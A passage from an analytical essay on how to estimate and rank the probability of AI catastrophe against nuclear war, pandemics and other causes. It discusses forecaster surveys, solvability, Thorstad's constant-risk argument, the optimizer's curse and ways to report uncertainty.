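The second row isn't quite a single source either, since it combines 29 AI experts with 13 nuclear experts, and the two fields may attract worried people to different degrees. The AI experts' own estimate for nuclear war would be better, but the closest published figure is the 0.19% from experts whose field wasn't nuclear risk. If the AI experts were typical of that group, they saw AI as 16 times as dangerous as nuclear war, which would give AI a lead of 2.4 points.

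The ratio of AI risk to nuclear war risk varies across other single sources. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave AI 5% and nuclear war 1%, which is a factor of five again. The public gave 2% to each. Toby Ord gave AI 10% and nuclear war 0.1%, so AI scores four points higher than nuclear war on his estimates.

Even within one source, the ranking can depend on which outcome is used. The superforecasters thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, but for the death of over a tenth of humanity they gave nuclear war 4% and AI 2.13%. They seem to have expected about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 to end in extinction, compared with one AI catastrophe in six. In the tournament's written discussions, forecasters argued that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that people on remote Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra would probably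 survive. They also disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

The choice of deadline can also reverse the ranking. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear war to cause it by 2050.

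A low estimate for AI doesn't always mean a low rank. In a separate survey after the tournament, the institute asked most of the participants about engineered diseases. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from them by 2100 at 0.01%. That is 38 times lower than the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI, so AI scores 3.2 points higher. Ord gives engineered pandemics 3.3%, only three times lower than his figure for AI, so AI scores one point higher. The superforecasters are much less worried than Ord about both dangers, but they put AI further ahead of pandemics than he does. If an analyst combined Ord's 3.3% for pandemics with the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI, pandemics would lead by 1.9 points, even though both sources rank AI higher.

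### When a higher probability means less can be done

The simple formula keeps solvability fixed when the probability rises, but people who think catastrophe is likely often also think it is hard to prevent. According to 80,000 Hours, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is basically impossible to make advanced AI safe with current methods, and see stopping development as the only answer. Many people at AI companies expect to fix the problems in the normal course of building the systems. Most people in AI safety are in between, and think a solution is possible but needs a lot of research.

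Hadshar points out that it doesn't matter whether a completely intractable risk is high or low. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky describes the link between risk and solvability with an S-shaped "logistic success curve". Near the bottom, where failure is almost certain, extra effort barely improves the chance of success, and near the top there is little left to improve. Effort achieves most in the middle, where Karnofsky thinks we are.

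For example, if doubling the effort always cuts the odds of catastrophe by a tenth, a starting probability of 50% falls to 47.4% (odds of 1 fall to 0.9), a drop of 2.6 percentage points. A starting probability of 99% falls to 98.89% (odds of 99 fall to 89.1), a drop of only 0.11 points.

| Probability of catastrophe | Percentage points removed | Scale | Solvability | Scale + solvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
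| 1% | 0.10 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 16.0 | 5.9 | 21.9 |
| 50% | 2.63 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 22.8 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 17.9 | 4.1 | 22.0 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 18.0 | 2.1 | 20.1 |

Under this assumption, someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 90% has almost the same reason to work on AI as someone who puts it at 10%, and someone at 99% has no more reason than someone at 1%. The simple formula is nearly right for small risks. Above 50%, a higher probability lowers the total.

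The curve is only a model, and it depends on the kind of work the analyst is considering. A pessimist might think that technical research is close to useless but that governments could still agree to halt development, and should then give research a low solvability score and campaigning for a halt a higher one. An optimist who trusts companies to fix any problems may think extra safety researchers would add very little, so a low probability of catastrophe can also come with low solvability.

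The safest approach is to take the probability of catastrophe and the fraction of it that extra work would remove from the same view, and multiply them before averaging across views. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 90% and thinks doubling the effort would remove a thousandth of it, or 0.09 percentage points. An optimist puts the risk at 0.5% and thinks doubling the effort would remove a tenth of it, or 0.05 percentage points. The average of their answers is 0.07 percentage points. If an analyst instead averages the probabilities to get 45% and the fractions to get 5%, the extra work appears to remove 2.3 percentage points. That is about 33 times too much and adds three points to AI's total score, because it assumes the problem is both large and easy to reduce, which neither person believes.

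### When every century is equally dangerous

The formula also assumes that the value of the future doesn't depend on the probability of catastrophe. David Thorstad challenges this assumption in *High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, using a model from Ord.

Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same probability r of extinction. Let F be the expected value of the future if humanity is sure to survive the present century. Then F includes v for this century, plus a 1 − r chance of surviving the next one and being in the same position again:

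F = v + (1 − r)F

F = v ÷ r

Without any intervention, humanity has a 1 − r chance of getting through this century, so the future is worth (1 − r)F. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to F. The gain is:

F − (1 − r)F = rF = r × (v ÷ r) = v

The gain from removing this century's risk doesn't depend on the probability. With a risk of 20% per century, F is five centuries' worth of value, so removing a 20% chance of losing it gains one century's worth. With a risk of 0.1%, F is a thousand centuries' worth, and removing a 0.1% chance of losing it also gains one century's worth. A higher risk makes removing this century's risk more likely to matter, but it also makes humanity more likely to die out soon afterwards, and these effects cancel exactly.

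Partial reductions work the same way. Halving the risk gains half a century of value, whether it goes from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth less to a pessimist. It gains a twentieth of a century if r is 20% and half a century if r is 2%.

The constant 18 in the score includes the value of the future, which in the constant-risk model falls as fast as the probability rises. Doubling p adds 0.6 points, but the shorter expected future subtracts the same amount. Since r covers extinction from every cause, AI's score depends only on its share of the total extinction risk. Ord puts AI at 10% out of a total of 1 in 6, a share of 60%. The superforecasters put it at 0.38% out of 1%, a share of 38%. Their scores for AI are normally 2.8 points apart, but with constant risk they differ by only 0.4.

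The result barely changes how AI ranks against nuclear war or pandemics, because the same value F multiplies the risk from each. It mainly affects how these risks compare with problems like malaria. If removing this century's risk would add at most one more century of human life, a tiny reduction in that risk may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

Higher risk doesn't make prevention more valuable in more optimistic versions of the model either. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 50 centuries like the present when r is 0.2%, but only half a century when r is 20%. If all centuries are equally valuable but the 10% cut applies to this century and every later one, the gain is still only five ninths of a century when r is 20%.

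*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a parallel conclusion about how people behave. In its economic model, people who face a greater risk of extinction become more impatient, so they have less incentive to invest in preventing it. If that is right, a higher estimate might reduce prevention rather than increase it.

### If the danger passes

Thorstad's result depends on the risk staying high, but many people who worry about AI believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if people learn to manage new technologies. If this century is the only dangerous one, the future after it has a large value that hardly depends on r, and removing the risk is worth r times that value, as in the original formula.

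Thorstad accepts this, but shows that the danger has to end soon and almost completely. The values below are for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in this century only, measured in centuries of human life:

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Dangerous period lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

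He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this risk for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense for that person to spend a great deal on surviving until Monday. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die even after surviving the weekend, so that person might do better to enjoy the time left.

Matthew Rendall argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024) that a constant risk is a poor model for AI, because the danger may come mainly from one transition. Superintelligent AI may also be impossible to build, and if people build a safe one, it might protect them from the other dangers. Rendall thinks it reasonable to put a 5% or 10% chance on something securing humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall answered that the figure was a subjective judgement and that 0.5% seemed too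 low.

Even a 5% chance that the risk later falls sharply changes the result. Suppose the risk has a 5% chance of dropping to 0.01% per century after this one and a 95% chance of staying at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.02 × 10,000, or 200 centuries, in the first case and 0.1 centuries in the second. The weighted average is about 10 centuries, a hundred times what the constant-risk model gives, and nearly all of it is proportional to this century's risk. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that the enormous value of a long future is cancelled only if there is essentially no chance of the risk ever falling to essentially zero, which is very hard to justify.

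Thorstad's best reply is that the pessimists' own reasoning undermines their hope that the risk will fall. They think the risk is high now because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still. He also doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will reduce the danger enough. One economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero, but it treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most pessimists blame technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources as well as possible, which they rarely do when the benefits go to other countries and later generations.

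The argument is unresolved for AI. Thorstad mentions that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks, but leaves this possibility aside as too difficult to settle in one paper. It is central to Rendall's case. An analyst who puts a high value on preventing an AI catastrophe is therefore also relying on the probability that a world that survives AI will stay safe. Published estimates of that probability are much rarer than estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe.

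## Whether to use one number, and how to report a range

Every scale score for AI starts with somebody's judgement of how likely a catastrophe is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore these judgements. They think nobody has a good reason for any particular figure, though they don't object in principle to giving a one-off event a probability.

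### What would justify a figure

An insurer can estimate the chance that a driver will crash by counting crashes among similar drivers, but there are no similar cases to count for an AI catastrophe. People have suggested comparing it to the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and past accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

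A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed and what they know about how size relates to frequency. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a tested theory of either.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record is almost no evidence of skill with rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. Showing the difference reliably would take about a hundred million questions with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

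Those numbers depend heavily on the mix of questions. If every question concerned an event with a one in a million chance, the forecaster who says 1% would expect three such events in 300 questions. If none happened, the evidence would favour the other forecaster by about 20 to 1. So a few hundred independent questions about rare events could reveal this fault, although a good record on bank failures and earthquakes still wouldn't prove much about forecasts of AI catastrophe.

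Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so a forecaster who finds a wide range of probabilities plausible does best by reporting their mean, which may be far above the median. Reporting the mean is fine for a scale score, because the expected loss depends on the mean.

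Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies only to governments, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A state that restricts the release of AI models burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast, so it owes them a justification. A donor choosing a charity doesn't owe anyone that kind of justification, but has the same weak evidence.

### Leaving AI out is also a choice

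Katja Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that policy already rests on somebody's guess, and a ranking makes this easy to see. In the example where AI has 10 points for neglectedness and solvability and its made-up rival totals 24, the two tie if the probability of catastrophe is 1%. Even without naming a figure, a donor who leaves AI off the list and funds the rival is acting as if the probability were below 1%, and one who funds AI is acting as if it were above.

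A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI development, they are surely too unreliable to support the essay's claim that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter agreed, but asked whether the policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

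The essay sets aside the possibility that forecasts are too low, on the grounds that people who want to limit others' freedom have the burden of proof. That argument is reasonable for a law, but it is much weaker when a donor is choosing between malaria nets and AI research, since neither choice limits anyone's freedom.

Grace's reply also has a gap, because having to guess doesn't make the guesses good enough to rank by. A donor could fund only work with strong evidence behind it, which would exclude most work on AI without the donor having to take a view on the risk. If the guesses are bad enough, that policy might do better than following the best available ones.

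### Why the top problem is probably overestimated

Suppose an analyst scores thirty problems, and each score is as likely to be too high as too low. The top score is probably too high, because errors that raise a score also make it more likely to come top. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that we should expect the top-ranked option to turn out worse than estimated even when no individual estimate is biased. Bidders for building contracts face a similar risk, because the lowest bid tends to come from the firm that most underestimated its costs.

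If all the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error when there are three options and about two when there are thirty, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If that standard deviation is 2 points on the scale score, the estimate is 1.7 points too high with three options and about 4 with thirty. So luck alone could put the winner among thirty equal problems 4 points above a typical one, the gap that 80,000 Hours treats as grounds for reasonable confidence.

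The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate of the chosen option's value too optimistic but doesn't make the choice a bad one. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can be a mistake when some estimates are much less certain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), titotal simulated a choice among thirty charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. Half the charities were well studied, with typical errors of 50 lives, and half were speculative, with typical errors of 200. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly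 twice as many lives.

This supports the donor who insists on strong evidence, but titotal found that keeping every charity on the list and adjusting the uncertain estimates worked even better. The simulation also assumed that the speculative charities were no better on average. People who worry about extinction would dispute that assumption, because they think preventing extinction could be worth far more than anything a well-studied charity does.

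### Shrinking a score of 16

The adjustment comes from Smith and Winkler, who call it "disciplined skepticism". The analyst needs a prior, meaning a view of what the score would be before looking at the estimate. Let m be the average true score of the problems under consideration, s the standard deviation of those true scores, and e the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Then:

adjusted score = m + α × (estimate − m), where α = 1 ÷ (1 + (e ÷ s)²)

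Suppose m is 12 and s is 2, so about two thirds of problems have true scores between 10 and 14. An analyst gives AI 16, with an error of 2. Since e and s are equal, α is ½, and the adjusted score is 12 + ½ × 4, or 14. The estimate has moved halfway to the prior, and the matching probability has fallen from 10% to 1%. Other errors give these results:

| Standard deviation of the error | α | Adjusted score | Matching probability |
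|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 15.8 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 15.2 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 14.0 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 0.25% |

If a better-understood rival has a scale score of 14 with an error of only 0.5, its score shrinks to 13.9, and AI's two-point lead on scale almost disappears.

However, scores are logarithms, so 14 is the middle of the analyst's adjusted range, not the score of the mean probability. An analyst who ranks by the shrunken scores alone is implicitly using a geometric mean. After the adjustment, the analyst's uncertainty about AI still has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve, the mean probability is a little under 4%, which scores about 15. The rival's mean scores 14.0, so AI keeps about one point of its lead in expected value.

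The prior is the weakest part of the calculation because it needs a set of comparable problems, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that this reference class is missing. If the right comparison is with past predictions of human extinction, m might be 8, and the same estimate would shrink to 12. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2011 that estimates built from rough guesses always need this kind of adjustment, that a formula can rarely produce a reasonable one, and that most people who try to adjust their estimates do so far too little.

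It's also possible to adjust an estimate twice for the same problem. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from follow-ups to one experiment, and titotal thinks adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse on top would be wrong. Likewise, Joe Carlsmith had already lowered his probability to allow for a general suspicion of detailed pictures of the future, so it should be reduced less than a figure taken straight from a model.

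### Whether disagreement measures the error

The formula needs a value for e, the error, and the obvious source is the spread of forecasters' answers. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of the nonzero answers for AI extinction had scores from 6.0 to 17.1. If the scores followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 3.4 points. With that value for e, the formula shrinks an estimate of 16 to 13.0.

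But 3.4 points is the spread among individuals. An analyst who averages about 110 people's scores could argue that independent errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of 3.4 ÷ √110, or about 0.3. The 16 then shrinks only to 15.9. The same answers support either figure, depending on how much of the error the forecasters share, which we can't tell from the spread.

titotal gives an example from terrorism that shows how much error people could share. Researchers listed over 13,000 attacks across fifty years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks that deadly occurred. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next fifty years. Everyone who extends the same line will get the same answer. But if the true line curves down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times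 too high, and nobody would know from the agreement.

Using disagreement as the error would also understate the error in groups whose members copy one another. A close-knit community that had settled on 10% would need hardly any shrinkage, while a varied group with the same average would need a lot. Disagreement can overstate the error if people have different outcomes in mind. When people disagree widely on a clearly worded question, many of them must be badly wrong, but people who agree closely may be wrong too. A cautious analyst should try several values of e, including some larger than the spread within any one group.

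### Four ways to report the uncertainty

A percentage on its own can mislead even when everyone accepts it. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her probability of catastrophe was only 15%. They would reserve that label for people about a thousand times less worried, a difference of six points in scale score. A reader who heard only "techno-optimist" would miss that difference.

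The simplest improvement is to report a low and a high case alongside the central estimate. With the superforecasters' 0.38% as the low case, 1.7% as the central estimate and the AI experts' 3% as the high case, AI totals 23.2, 24.5 and 25.0 against the rival's 24. A donor can then see that AI ranks below the rival in the low case and above it in the other two, and that the gap is never large. The low case should come from people with a different view. A commenter on titotal's post complained that "pessimistic" cases are often the same model with slightly worse inputs, which can't correct for anything the model leaves out.

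A full distribution over the probability contains more information than a single number. In the shrinkage example, half of the analyst's distribution for AI is below 1%, so there is an even chance that AI belongs behind the rival, although the mean puts it about one point ahead. That chance would matter to a foundation that could pay for research into which side of 1% the risk is on. Someone who has to accept or refuse a job this month can't wait for the research and may need only the mean. Lohn (2026) objects in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that using a distribution also means assuming a shape, such as a bell curve, that the evidence rarely justifies.

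An analyst can instead publish a separate ranking for each view. AI would rank behind the rival for readers who trust the superforecasters and ahead of it for those who trust the AI experts. A foundation can then divide its money among the views. A commenter from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving said they found this approach attractive partly because of the optimizer's curse. Karnofsky defends a related method called cluster thinking, which limits the influence of any single uncertain argument, however large the claimed benefit. He points to successful forecasting systems that combine many models. A critic replied that those systems average predictions, which doesn't limit the influence of any one of them. If a donor averages the predictions and then maximises expected value, the most extreme view can still decide the result. Limiting that view's influence is therefore a separate choice,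 and the success of those systems is not evidence for it.

A job-seeker usually can't divide a career in the same way, but personal fit may settle the question. 80,000 Hours gives 2 points for being a reasonable fit for a problem and 4 for being exceptionally well suited, a difference slightly larger than the 1.8 points between the superforecasters and the AI experts.

The remaining option is an imprecise probability, which is a range with no indication of which values inside it are more likely. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a version with two numbers. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. At least one side in six has a star, so Lohn sets "Belief" in rolling a star at 1/6. The three unseen sides could all have stars too, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you had to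 give a single probability, you might say 1/3, based on the sides you had seen.

Lohn applies this to the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, whose initial estimates were 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics might think they have strong evidence against catastrophe, covering about half of what they would need to know, while the concerned group might think it has almost no such evidence and is ignorant of nearly everything. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that the two groups' Beliefs differed too.

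These ranges are often too wide to rank with. In that example, the concerned group's numbers run from 0.05% to nearly 100%, which gives scores from 11.4 to 18. Combining experts' estimates is also awkward. For two experts who say 15% and 20%, Lohn's methods give a joint Belief between 3% and 32%, depending on the rule and on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe. Still, Lohn wants people to ask two questions alongside the probability that are useful in any format: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? A job-seeker who learns that ignorance accounts for most of the range has a reason to prefer work that would reduce that ignorance, or skills that would transfer to another problem.

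### When the range doesn't affect the ranking

A wide range matters only if it includes the probability at which AI ties with a rival cause. If AI again gets 10 points for neglectedness and solvability combined, it ties with a rival that scores 22 points when the probability is 0.1%. The superforecasters and the AI experts both gave higher probabilities than that, so AI ranks ahead for a donor who trusts either group. For a donor who trusts the 2023 sceptics, who started at 0.1% and ended at 0.12%, the two causes are practically tied. A rival that scores 29 points stays ahead of AI even if catastrophe is certain. Where the ranking is clear, as it is for the superforecasters, the AI experts and the 29-point rival, the donor gains nothing from further argument about the probability unless it also changes their view of solvability.

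The choice of source can also change the ranking. The 5% median and the 14.4% mean from Grace's 2023 survey are both above the 1% break-even point against the rival on 24, so an analyst who relies on that survey needn't choose between them. But the superforecasters' figure reverses the ranking, and it would be misleading to call the ranking robust without mentioning this.

### A statement to copy

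An analyst can summarize all of these choices in a short statement. The entries below use the tournament's estimates because both of its groups answered the same question. The scores for neglectedness, solvability and the rival are the made-up ones from the example, so anyone copying the statement should replace them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | AI causes human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The score treats this as a total loss of the future's value. |
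| Date | By 2100. |
| Baseline | Unconditional, so the forecasts allow for the prevention that people were expected to attempt. |
| Source | 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. |
| Pooling rule | The median of each group, then the mean of the two medians. |
| Central estimate | 1.7%, for a scale score of 14.5. |
| Range | 0.38% to 3%, for scores of 13.2 to 15.0. This is the gap between the groups' medians. Individual answers ran from zero to near certainty. |
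| Adjustments | None for the optimizer's curse or for who took part. |
| Ranking | With 6 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, AI totals 24.5 and the rival totals 24, which is a close call. |
| Break-even probability | 1%. This is inside the range, so the rival ranks first on the superforecasters' estimate and AI ranks first on the experts'. |
| Largest omission | AI takeovers that leave more than 5,000 survivors. If a quarter of takeovers cause extinction and every takeover is a total loss, the range becomes 1.5% to 12%, and AI ranks first throughout. |
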